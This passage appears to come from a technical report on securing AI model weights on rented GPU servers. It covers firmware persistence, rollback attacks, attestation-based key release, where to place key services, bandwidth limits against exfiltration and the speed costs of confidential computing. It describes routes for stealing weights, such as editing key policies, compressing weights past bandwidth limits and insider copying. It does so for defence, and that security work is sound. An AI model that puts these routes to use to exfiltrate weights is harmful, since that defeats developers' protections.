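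On a conventional server, an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to take control of the host and therefore the weights. GPU confidential computing blocks this direct route, but the attacker could still turn the server off or try to install older firmware with a known weakness.

On AWS's servers, commands from outside can reach the BMC only through the Nitro Controller. AWS has proved that the Controller's code for reading network commands has no memory-safety errors for any input. An attacker would therefore have to get past the Nitro Cards before they could exploit a flaw like the one in MegaRAC.

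The GPU board also has a controller. Server makers buy the eight GPUs and their switches from NVIDIA as a single assembly called HGX, which the HGX Management Controller manages. In early 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in the Hopper version, CVE-2024-0114, that let someone with administrator access to the server's BMC gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller as well. The two controllers come from different companies, and a weakness in one can expose the other.

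The switch trays in a 72-GPU rack are also computers with logins. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのネットワークOSに複数の脆弱性* (2026) covers three high-severity flaws that NVIDIA found in its own network software and disclosed in August 2026. One was in the SSH settings of NVOS, the operating system on those trays. Even when the hosts have no SSH, as in Nitro-style designs, the NVLink switches beside them may still have SSH that can be misconfigured.

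### Bit flips in GPU memory

Some weaknesses are in the memory chips themselves. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold another user's data. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto carried out GPUHammer, the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU. A single flipped bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

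The attack caused bit flips in an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Tests on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory, produced no flips. The attacker's program had to run on the same GPU as the victim's. The A6000's error-correcting code, which its owner can switch on, repaired the flips.

This is only a small concern for a developer using B300s, which have high-bandwidth memory and which AWS rents in sets of eight, each to a single customer. GPUHammer also damaged a model rather than copying it. Still, attackers have used bit flips in ordinary main memory to take over whole computers, so the A100 result shouldn't be taken as proof that newer chips are safe.

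### Firmware that outlives a tenant

Firmware in flash memory survives a restart, a power cut and the erasure of every drive. If a customer manages to change it, the change may still be there when the provider rents the server to someone else.

Eclypsium demonstrated this in 2019 in a project it named Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare metal server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business. They made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the machine. When they rented the same server again, the added account was gone but the altered firmware remained. IBM responded that it would rewrite the BMC's firmware before passing a server to the next customer.

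A real attacker could have left a back door and gained the same access to the next customer's server as the provider's own staff, without being bound by the rules that staff must follow. A provider could truthfully promise that its operators have no access while a former customer still does.

GPU servers have more places to hide such a change. The GPUs, NVSwitches and network cards in a DGX B300 total 20 devices, each with its own firmware. The main board, BMC, GPU board controller and drives also have their own firmware. Frequent repairs increase the risk because a replacement module arrives with firmware that someone else installed.

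Passthrough reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since a guest still sends commands directly to the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU rejects permanent administrative changes that come from the server's operating system. NVIDIA also works with cloud providers to make sure a malicious customer can't leave a GPU unusable for the next customer.

### Signatures, version limits and re-flashing

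The basic remedy is signed firmware, which NVIDIA's GPUs already require. After a GPU checks and loads its firmware, the hardware also prevents changes to it until the next reset.

A signature shows who approved the code, but not that the code is safe. Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker with access to the update channel could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. The usual defence is for the chip to record the oldest version it will accept, often by burning tiny fuses that it cannot restore. NVIDIA counts such rollback attacks among the threats that confidential computing must withstand.

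Once a provider burns a fuse to prevent rollback, its staff can't return to the old firmware, even if the update makes GPUs crash. Providers may therefore wait before raising the minimum version, and until they do, an attacker can still roll back to the vulnerable firmware. A developer should ask which versions the server's chips would still accept, as well as which version is running.

Providers can also overwrite a server's firmware with a clean copy between customers. But a compromised controller may carry out the update itself, in which case it could report success and keep the malicious version. Providers can avoid this by using a separate chip to write to the flash memory, or at least check it, while the controller is switched off.

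According to AWS, the Nitro System's Security Chip holds the BMC in reset along with the main processors, and the Nitro Controller's startup check covers the firmware of the main board and the BMC, plus "all other system firmware." Once the server is running, the Security Chip blocks bare metal customers from changing firmware.

This protection would have stopped the change that Eclypsium made to SoftLayer's BMC, but how far it extends on a GPU server is less clear. AWS names the firmware of the main board and the BMC, but not that of the GPUs, the NVSwitches or the controller on the GPU board, though its phrase "all other system firmware" may include them. A developer renting a P6-B300 has good reason to ask whether they are covered, because these parts are closest to the model weights.

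All of these measures require the developer to trust a design it can't inspect. Caliptra is an attempt to change that for the first stage of startup. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 as an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that starts first and on which trust in everything loaded later depends. Chip makers build it into their own processors, GPUs or network cards. It gives the chip an identity, measures the first firmware the chip loads and can sign a report of the result. The circuit design and firmware are public, so outsiders can check them for mistakes.

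An open root of trust still leaves the later firmware closed. It can show that a GPU started with a particular version of NVIDIA's firmware, but it can't show that the version is free of flaws. A customer also can't easily confirm that the factory built the published design without changes. The main benefit of an open root of trust for a developer would be that the processor, the GPU and the network card could all start in the same well-studied way, instead of each depending on its maker's private method.

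### How fast people are finding flaws

NVIDIA's bulletins for its GPU software have become much longer. heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported nine flaws in the October 2025 release. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported 14 in May 2026, and the September release had 114.

AI tools that search code for bugs are an obvious possible cause, but NVIDIA's published list of people who reported flaws offers little evidence of this. Among hundreds of entries, NVIDIA credits one flaw jointly to researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and an "Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine" called Atuin, and it thanks an AI agent belonging to Wiz. Most of the other entries are people or companies, who may have used AI. NVIDIA credits nobody for CVE-2026-47574, the most serious of the September flaws.

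AI probably contributed to the increase in reported flaws, given how many people now use it to read code, but nothing NVIDIA has published shows how much. Large batches of findings aren't enough to show that AI was used. One researcher is credited with 11 consecutive flaws in 2026, but NVIDIA's own security team was credited with 20 in a row in 2022, before today's AI tools existed. NVIDIA may also have changed how it groups or counts flaws.

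A long security bulletin is partly good news for a developer, because each entry is a flaw that NVIDIA has fixed. But attackers can use the bulletin to see where to look, and can compare the old driver with the new one to work out what changed, so the developer has to update quickly. Replacing the kernel driver means stopping the model, and the guest then has to reload the weights onto the GPUs.

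## Getting very large weight files onto the server

Every reload starts from files in storage. A 2 TB model kept in the provider's storage service has to cross the network and then pass through the server's drives or main memory before it reaches the GPUs, and the provider owns all of this equipment.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls the network, the storage and every machine outside the protected environment. A provider's staff might together control all of these. The developer therefore has to encrypt the weights before uploading them and make sure that only an approved guest gets the key.

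### Where the weights are readable

The table follows a file that the developer has encrypted itself, on a server with GPU confidential computing turned on.

| Place | Form of the weights | Who could read them there |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Encrypted with the developer's key | Only someone who has the key |
| Local drives used as a cache | Encrypted, if the guest saves the file as it arrived | Only someone who has the key |
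| Main memory, inside the guest | Plain | Anyone who controls the guest |
| Bounce buffer | Encrypted for the GPU | Only the guest and the GPU |
| GPU memory | Plain | Programs that the guest runs on the GPU |

With plain passthrough, host software could also read the weights in main memory and GPU memory.

Cloud storage services can encrypt files themselves, but they decrypt each file when sending it. This encryption helps if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but the provider's own software can still read the weights, so the developer has to encrypt them before uploading them.

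An earlier, unencrypted copy of the weights often exists too. Unless training took place in a protected environment, the developer stored the finished weights unencrypted at some point, possibly also on rented machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying this copy once the encrypted one is ready, and warn that an insecure backup could undo the protection.

The local drives in a DGX B300 hold about 31 TB, enough for 15 copies of the model, and a cached copy avoids a long download after a restart. Caching the file while it is still encrypted is safest. A guest could instead save the decrypted weights and rely on the Nitro Cards to encrypt the drives, but the developer would then have to trust AWS's promise about its design.

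Decrypted weights can also reach a drive by accident. When an operating system runs short of memory, it may swap some of the memory's contents to disk, and a crash dump may save all of them. A developer should turn off swapping and crash dumps in the guest, or encrypt their output with a key the guest keeps in memory.

The guest can decrypt the weights one block at a time and pass each block to the GPU, so it never needs to hold the whole model in main memory.

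The developer has to divide the file to encrypt it with AES-GCM. AES-GCM numbers its 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter, so one encrypted message can contain at most about 69 GB, and a 2 TB model needs at least 30 messages. One key can also safely encrypt only a limited amount of data in total. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights are more likely than ordinary files to exceed that limit, especially if a developer uses the same key for many models.

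### How the key reaches the guest

Developers can use envelope encryption to avoid sending terabytes through a key management service (KMS). A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts the data key. The encrypted, or wrapped, data key can be stored beside the weights. When a server starts, the KMS has to unwrap only the 32-byte data key.

Key release works as follows in the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe:

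1. The guest generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in its own memory.
2. The hardware gives the guest a signed report of the software it is running, with the new public key inside.
3. The guest sends the report and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the software in the report with what the developer has approved.
5. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the guest's public key and sends it back.
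6. The guest recovers the data key with its private key and begins decrypting the weights.

The host carries these messages but can't read the data key. It could try to put its own public key in the request, but it would need a signed report that contains that key.

AWS offers this process for ordinary rented servers through NitroTPM. When a request includes a signed report, AWS returns the data key encrypted for the guest and leaves the reply's plaintext key field empty. An example policy from AWS releases the key only if the request comes from a server with the right assigned role and the report contains the expected measurements of that server's startup software.

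A report can include a nonce, a one-time number that proves the report is new, but AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* (2025) says that AWS KMS does not use it, so protection against replay comes from the key pair. Someone who sends an old report gets back a data key encrypted to the old public key, which they can't decrypt without the old private key. The guest should create a new pair at every start and never write the private key to disk.

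The developer also has to turn the check on. According to AWS, its default key policy gives the account that owns a key full access to it, including permission to decrypt. Until the developer adds conditions about the report, an authorised user can get the data key without one, even if everything on the server is built correctly.

The developer also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the software. After the developer fixes a flaw in the guest's software, the old version still produces a valid report, so an attacker could start that version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a protected environment). NVIDIA fixes dozens of driver flaws at a time, so a developer will have to remove old versions from the policy often, and can do so only after every server has moved to the new one.

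### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS. The table adds what each would mean for a provider insider and for someone who has stolen an administrator's account.

| Location of the KMS | Could a provider insider defeat it? | Could a stolen administrator account defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | Yes, if the insider can get around the service's design | Yes, by editing the key's policy |
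| The developer's machines, away from the provider | Not directly; the insider would need a false report or a flaw in an approved guest | A cloud account would not be enough, but an account that manages the KMS would |
| Inside the protected environment | Only by breaking into that environment | Probably not, unless the account can change which software the environment trusts |

**The provider's service** is the most convenient option because it can already check the provider's reports, but it puts the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them with the same company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that the provider effectively has physical and network access to such a service and could bypass its policies.

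AWS disputes this for its own KMS, saying that nobody, including its operators, has any way to view or export a plain key, even during disaster recovery. The keys exist in readable form only inside dedicated security hardware, for the few milliseconds it takes to use them. However, an attacker doesn't need to see the key, only to get the service to unwrap one data key. AWS says the hardware uses a key only for authorised requests from the customer or someone acting for it, but this is again a promise about design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider what a provider could do if it broke that promise.

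A stolen account is the more ordinary danger, because the thief needs no help from the provider's staff. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a thief takes over the developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the key's policy to allow decryption. AWS's *Default key policy* warns that key administrators can give themselves permissions that the policy did not originally include, so even a strict attestation condition offers little protection if the same account can delete it.

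Removing every administrator from the policy doesn't fully solve the problem either. According to AWS, if nobody can manage a key, the customer has to ask AWS Support to restore access. AWS therefore has a procedure for changing who controls a key, though this doesn't mean that support staff can read keys. A developer should find out what proof of identity the procedure requires and how many AWS employees have to approve a request.

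On Bedrock, AWS runs the deployment accounts that hold the models. If the keys belong to those accounts too, AWS writes the policies on who may decrypt the weights.

**A KMS on the developer's own machines** keeps the policy out of the provider's control. The developer must then protect the keys, secure a connection that may cross the internet, and check attestation reports correctly. A mistake in checking the reports would let an impostor obtain a key. The machines should also be outside the provider's data centre, or the provider's staff could attack the KMS the same way they could attack a rented server.

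AWS offers a compromise in which its KMS relies on keys in a key manager that the developer runs outside AWS. The developer could disconnect that manager in an emergency. Requests still go through AWS's service, so the developer would need to know whether its key manager can examine the attestation report or has to rely on AWS's assurance that the check succeeded.

**A KMS inside the protected environment** gives the strongest protection, because the key never exists anywhere else and no outside administrator can edit its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by RAND, an American research institute, that effectively requires this arrangement for models that need protection from the most capable attackers, including states.

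A protected environment may have no trusted permanent storage. One solution is to leave it running and keep the key to the weights in its encrypted memory. If every copy of the environment then stops at once, because of a power failure or a bad update, the key is lost and the developer has to encrypt and upload the weights again. Running several copies at different sites would reduce this risk, though each copy would have to check the others' attestation reports before sharing the key.

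### Offline keys in a fleet that keeps restarting

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt weights. A thief could not request keys from it at any other time. A person could also approve each connection. This would work well for a model that runs on a few servers for months at a time.

At the rate that Saereesitthipitak and colleagues recorded on NVIDIA's cluster, the programs serving models on a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would restart about 5,000 times a day, or once every 17 seconds.

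Many of these restarts wouldn't need the KMS, because a guest that stays up can keep the data key in memory. But even if the guest needed a new key only for the 23% of restarts that may have affected the GPUs, the larger fleet would need about 1,100 key releases a day. If each approval took one person five minutes, about four people would have to be on duty around the clock. They would also see so many routine requests that they might well approve a false one without noticing. The developer also starts extra servers at busy times, which adds more requests.

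It makes more sense for people to approve each new version of the guest's software and let the KMS release keys automatically to servers that run it. The developer can then compare every key release with its own record of servers it has started. A key release with no matching server should trigger an alarm, as should a sudden rise in the total number of key releases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights, whichever location the developer chooses.

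A model that few people may use can still have its weights on many servers. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the invitation-only Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which went on general release with stronger safeguards. The keys to those weights therefore have to be available wherever Fable 5 runs.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

If an attacker does reach the plain weights, their size gives the developer one more chance to stop the theft. A server that answers questions has to receive terabytes of weights but sends out very little. If it produced 50,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, it would send only 1.6 megabits per second. At that speed, 2 TB would take almost four months to leave.

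The time in seconds is the size in bits divided by the speed in bits per second. For a 2 TB file, which is 16 trillion bits:

| Outbound speed | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 1.6 megabits per second | 116 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 800 gigabits per second (one network card in a DGX B300) | 20 seconds |

Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025. They restrict how fast data can leave the environments that contain weights, and security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who controlled much of its infrastructure would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists the limits among its main protections for "multi-terabyte model weights". According to ai.rud.is,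 the August report still lists them but redacts caveats on six of the ten protections without identifying which six. Anthropic doesn't give the speeds, so outsiders can't place the limits in the table.

A bandwidth limit helps only if somebody notices the transfer in time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models the attacker's chance of escaping detection as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection per day and T is the length of the transfer in days. If p is 50%, an attacker sending 2 TB would escape about 28% of the time at 100 megabits per second and about 99% of the time at 10 gigabits per second.

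The same researchers found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could compress its weights by 16 to 100 times. Those ratios are relative to weights stored at two bytes per parameter, so a model already stored at one byte would shrink by about 8 to 50 times. The 44 hours would fall to between 53 minutes and five and a half hours. The exact ratio is uncertain because the results with retraining come from models hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model, but a developer shouldn't base its limit on the uncompressed size.

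The limit also has to cover the whole fleet, because a thousand servers, each allowed 100 megabits per second, could together send 2 TB in under three minutes. Servers that share a model need very fast links to one another, so the developer can't slow every network card. It has to put the limit where traffic leaves the cluster, and the encrypted weights in storage should also be behind that limit.

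With envelope encryption, a thief who can copy the encrypted file from storage only needs to get the data key out of the server. The key is 32 bytes long and would take less than three microseconds to send at 100 megabits per second, so no practical bandwidth limit would stop it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable to store encrypted weights with less protection than the guest gets, but they also warn that thieves may take the encrypted file and wait for a way to decrypt it. Changing the key later doesn't protect a stolen copy.

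### When the provider runs the network

These limits work best against an outsider who has broken into the guest, or an employee of the developer who tries to send the weights out. They are less effective against provider staff because the provider may own the equipment that enforces them. Someone authorised to manage the provider's network might be able to raise the limit, exempt one destination or stop the alarm from reaching the developer.

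The developer can set a second limit in the guest's own software, which the provider can't change without getting into the guest. But with plain passthrough, host software could read the weights directly from memory and send the copy over a connection that bypasses the guest, where this limit wouldn't apply.

Provider staff may be able to avoid the limit on outbound traffic. If they copied the weights to another machine in the same data centre, the copy might never pass the point where the developer measures that traffic. They could also carry the weights out on a drive. Brown and colleagues do not study this case because they assume that the attacker is not a physical insider and has to use the network. The encrypted file is even easier for staff to copy because it is already in the provider's storage.

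A bandwidth limit still makes theft harder for a provider employee who works on servers but has no authority over the network, because that person would need a colleague's help or a second set of stolen credentials. How much this helps depends on how strictly the provider separates the two jobs, which the developer can't observe from inside a guest. If the provider's management as a whole is hostile, the limit offers no protection, and the security of the weights depends on the guest's encryption and on who controls the data key.

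A developer could take over this control by running the gateway itself. Bare metal rentals make this more practical if the provider lets the developer place its own network equipment between the servers and the outside. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices to explore what it would take to run them air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. It plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future. Most of the work so far has been to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity, and Anthropic did not concentrate on matching physical security. Provider technicians with access to the cables could still connect an isolated server to another network.

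## What the protection costs in speed

GPU confidential computing slows a server's token output, by about 1% to about half in published estimates. The GPUs do their arithmetic at almost full speed with the protection on. Most of the delay comes from passing data and commands between the guest and the GPUs, and some comes from exchanging data among the GPUs. Developers can avoid much of this delay by changing their inference software.

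### Where the delay comes from

Yin and Wang ran large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed with the protection on. A chain of 96,000 multiplications, which the GPU ran without contacting the CPU, took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. This fits NVIDIA's design, which leaves the GPU's memory unencrypted.

Copying through the bounce buffer is far slower. A single program sent data to the B300 at 55.48 GB per second without the protection and 11.26 GB per second with it. The processor has to encrypt each block in software, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that each GPU's encrypted session uses only about one processor core. More threads didn't help, and on a B200 the speed fell from 10.2 GB per second with one thread to 5.4 GB per second with sixteen. Yin and Wang reached 34.18 GB per second by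 running several processes, each with its own CUDA context (a program's private session with the GPU).

The protection also adds a fixed delay to every command sent to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds to submit one piece of work to a B200 without the protection and 15.7 with it. On a group of eight GPUs, the time with protection rose to about 31 microseconds.

These delays add up because generating a token takes many commands. In one test, Asad and Grunseid ran a small model on a single B200 with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. vLLM handled eight requests at once and submitted about 185 pieces of work per step. At 12 extra microseconds each, these should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured step time grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

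Small copies can also leave the GPU idle. After each step, the guest copies the chosen token back from the GPU. Normally the processor prepares the next step during this copy, but with the protection on, it has to wait for the copy to finish. When Asad and Grunseid ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced GPU utilisation from 74% to 57% and throughput by 39%.

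The two studies disagree about which of these delays slows vLLM most. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown mainly to the commands. Yin and Wang ruled out the commands and traced almost all of a 1.56-second slowdown to 1,138 small copies, each of which took about 1,389 microseconds instead of 32. Yin and Wang tested a larger model with 128 requests at a time, so each explanation may be right for its own set-up.

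### Which workloads lose the most

A workload slows down most if it often crosses between guest and GPU, or has to wait for a large copy. Yin and Wang's results on a B300 server show that the slowdown varies widely. All the models they tested have openly available weights and are much smaller than a frontier model.

| Workload | Model | Protection off | Protection on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
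| Light traffic, about 1.2 requests per second | GPT-OSS-120B | 1,193 tokens/s | 1,180 tokens/s | −1% |
| Continuous generation | Qwen3.6-27B | 3,302 tokens/s | 2,873 tokens/s | −13% |
| Continuous generation | Gemma-4-31B | 2,357 tokens/s | 2,022 tokens/s | −14% |
| Continuous generation, model with experts | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,282 tokens/s | 3,981 tokens/s | −25% |
| Continuous generation, model with experts | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5,583 tokens/s | 4,040 tokens/s | −28% |
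| Restoring cached context | Qwen2.5-3B | 405 ms to first token | 935 ms to first token | +131% |

The 1% figure is a poor measure of capacity, because a server with time to spare can absorb the delay. Mixture-of-experts models lose more speed because they make more small transfers across the protection boundary at each step.

Cached context, usually called the KV cache, is the intermediate results that a model keeps for the earlier part of a conversation. Inference software often moves this cache to main memory to free space on the GPU, then copies it back when the user sends another message. In Yin and Wang's test, the software had to copy back about 1.1 GiB for each request before the model could start answering.

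The protection slows small batches more because the fixed delays are spread over fewer tokens. Verma and Drean ran the model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with standard vLLM (*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, 2026). Confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 118% for a single request with a short prompt, and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts.

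Protection slows long answers the least. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on eight B200 GPUs with tuned software. Protection reduced speed by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and by 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The model processes the whole prompt before it starts generating an answer, and the GPUs exchange a large amount of encrypted data during that stage. A longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

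### From Hopper to Blackwell

Results on the earlier Hopper chips were fairly encouraging. For *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) rented an H100 with 94 GB of memory from Microsoft's Azure and ran the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on it with vLLM. The protection reduced throughput by 4–8%, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), a later test on a similar chip, found a larger slowdown. It used one 80 GB H100 on Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, respectively. The paper gives the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected speed instead of the unprotected one.

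On a single H200, Verma and Drean found an 8% loss for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity, but their larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B, so the GPU has less work at each step to overlap with the delay.

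The protection slows Blackwell GPUs proportionally more than Hopper GPUs, mainly because Blackwell GPUs finish their own work sooner. Yin and Wang measured almost the same protected copying speed on a Hopper H200 (10.03 GB per second) as on a Blackwell B300 (11.26 GB per second), so the faster GPU spends a larger share of its time waiting. Verma and Drean also found that issuing a command with the protection on takes 3.5 times as long on Blackwell, compared with about twice as long on Hopper. They couldn't explain the difference and think only NVIDIA can.

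Blackwell's encrypted NVLink also slows communication between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid timed a common operation in which four B200s add up their results, and its speed fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16%, although the paper's table lists it as 10%. The typical delay for a small message between GPUs rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Encryption can't be the whole reason for the delay, though, because the delay is similar on Hopper, where NVLink is unencrypted. Verma and Drean found an extra 9–13 microseconds per exchange on Hopper and 10–15 on Blackwell. They also confirm that this mode disables NVLink SHARP on Blackwell, so the GPUs must add up their results themselves.

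A developer can reduce the slowdown by splitting a model across fewer GPUs. With MiniMax-M2.7, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. This works only if the model fits in the memory of fewer GPUs, and a two-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter needs all eight GPUs of a B300 server.

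### How much speed software can recover

Yin and Wang's simplest fix is to turn off a vLLM option that overlaps copying with preparation for the next step. The option normally saves time, but under the protection the copies can't overlap, so the B300 pays for the extra coordination and gets nothing in return. They tested the change on Qwen3.6-27B with 128 simultaneous requests:

- 4,522 tokens per second with the protection off
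- 3,550 with the protection on and the usual settings
- 4,104 with the protection on and the overlap turned off

The change recovered 57% of the lost speed. It also cut the wait for restored context from 935 to 413 milliseconds, almost as short as without the protection. The mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained less. Its speed rose from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second, compared with 5,282 without the protection.

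A second fix keeps the overlap but moves the waiting to a separate thread, so the main program can carry on. With 512 simultaneous requests, this patch of about 30 lines raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the unprotected server. The patch therefore recovered about half of the gap. Yin and Wang describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's speed as a share of the unprotected server's. They did not repeat the test on the B300. The same idea gave a gain of 6–7% on an H200.

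Asad and Grunseid got closer to full speed with NVIDIA's patches for SGLang, another open-source inference program. The patches also move the waiting to a separate thread. On one B200 running the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the median speed loss across ten combinations of prompt and answer length was 1.2%, and the worst was 6.5%.

Another technique is the CUDA graph, which records a fixed sequence of GPU work so that the CPU can start all of it with one command. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test of a model's generation step, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with everything in one graph. Real inference programs usually have to break the sequence into pieces, so they benefit less.

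Some standard performance advice also stops working. Programmers usually lock, or "pin", a block of main memory in place so that the GPU can copy from it quickly. Verma and Drean found that a protected B300 copied from pinned memory at 4–11 GB per second, compared with 15 GB per second from ordinary memory. They also advise testing speculative decoding, in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. On a single Blackwell GPU, speculative decoding roughly tripled the overhead, from 21–26% to about 70%.

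Faster encryption code probably won't make much difference. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it uses the processor's wider vector instructions, but when Yin and Wang disabled wide-vector encryption, copying speed fell by only 3.4%. Disabling the processor's basic encryption instructions cut copying speed from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second.

### NVIDIA's 98% and the other figures

NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of unprotected speed. It tested this with Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, on B300 hardware with patched SGLang, using seven batch sizes, each with short and long prompts. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging about 4%. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98%, so a developer planning capacity should expect closer to 96%, even on NVIDIA's own numbers.

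NVIDIA's results table also omits the time to first token, a delay that users notice, although NVIDIA lists it among the things it recorded. Wang and colleagues found that this delay grew more than throughput fell, at least on the H100.

The small speed losses NVIDIA reported are still believable, because Asad and Grunseid measured similar ones on B200s with similar patches. The much larger losses mostly come from inference software that nobody had adapted to the protection. Differences in traffic, answer length and the number of GPUs explain much of the rest.

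Most of the people measuring Blackwell have a stake in the results. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models in protected environments for its customers, Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala. These companies have reason to show that the speed loss is manageable, though they also published losses of 30% or more. Many of the B300 results come from single runs, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little.

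### Loading two terabytes

The measured copying speeds give a rough time for a cold start. Suppose a guest has a two-trillion-parameter model in main memory, at one byte per parameter, and has to put 250 GB on each of eight B300s. If all eight links run at the speeds that Yin and Wang measured for one GPU, the final copy takes:

| Protection | Speed per GPU | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 55.48 GB/s | 4.5 seconds |
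| On, one process per GPU | 11.26 GB/s | 22 seconds |
| On, several processes per GPU | 34.18 GB/s | 7.3 seconds |

These figures are best cases. Without the protection, the GPUs would together receive 444 GB per second, which might strain the server's main memory. With several processes per GPU, the processors would have to encrypt about 273 GB per second.

Storage will often be slower than either method. At 200 gigabits per second, the 2 TB of weights takes 80 seconds to reach the server. A guest that passes each block to the GPUs as it arrives would then finish loading at about the same time with the protection on or off. Encryption becomes the bottleneck only when storage delivers more than about 90 GB per second, or when the weights are already in main memory.

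The choice of loading program can affect load time far more than the protection does. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, about 63 GB of weights, onto one protected B300. The default loader took 287 seconds, and one that prepared several CUDA contexts in advance took 8.4 seconds. Both runs had the protection on, so this 34-fold difference does not show how much the protection slows loading. At the same rates, loading 250 GB per GPU would take about 19 minutes with the default loader and 33 seconds with the faster one.

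Slower loading hardly reduces a fleet's total capacity. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs is expected to have about 5,000 restarts a day. Even if each one reloaded an eight-GPU server and took 18 seconds longer, the delays would use less than 0.01% of the fleet's GPU time. Slower loading matters more when a developer needs extra servers quickly to handle a surge in requests.

### Choosing between encryption and a design promise

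A server with no operator access avoids these costs because the guest uses the GPUs directly, without encrypting what it sends them. AWS says the Nitro System gives customers practically all of the host's computing power and memory. The Nitro Cards do encrypt storage, but they use dedicated hardware, and AWS says this has no practical effect on speed. NVIDIA's unprotected test also passed the GPUs through to a virtual machine, so its comparison is a reasonable guide to how much speed a developer would lose by moving from plain passthrough to a confidential mode.

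The slowdown for inference on one server can be modest. A developer with 10,000 GPUs would need about 310 more to make up for a 3% loss, but nearly 3,900 more to make up for a 28% loss. Whether the protection is affordable depends heavily on the developer's engineers, who have to adapt the inference software and keep it adapted with each new version. A frontier developer can probably do that, and keeping the host's software away from the weights is worth losing a few percent of speed.

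The protection slows training more. Asad and Grunseid found that each training step on eight B200s took 11–13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18–32% on eight-GPU servers.

Those tests stayed within one server, while frontier training uses thousands. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 GB per second without the protection, because data can't travel directly from the GPU to the network card. Large models that run across several servers face the same limit. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same speed as without encryption across all 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, which would help models too big for one server. For a training run that spans many racks, relying on a provider's promise about its own design is still more practical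 than using this protection.

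## What attestation proves about a GPU server, and what it leaves out

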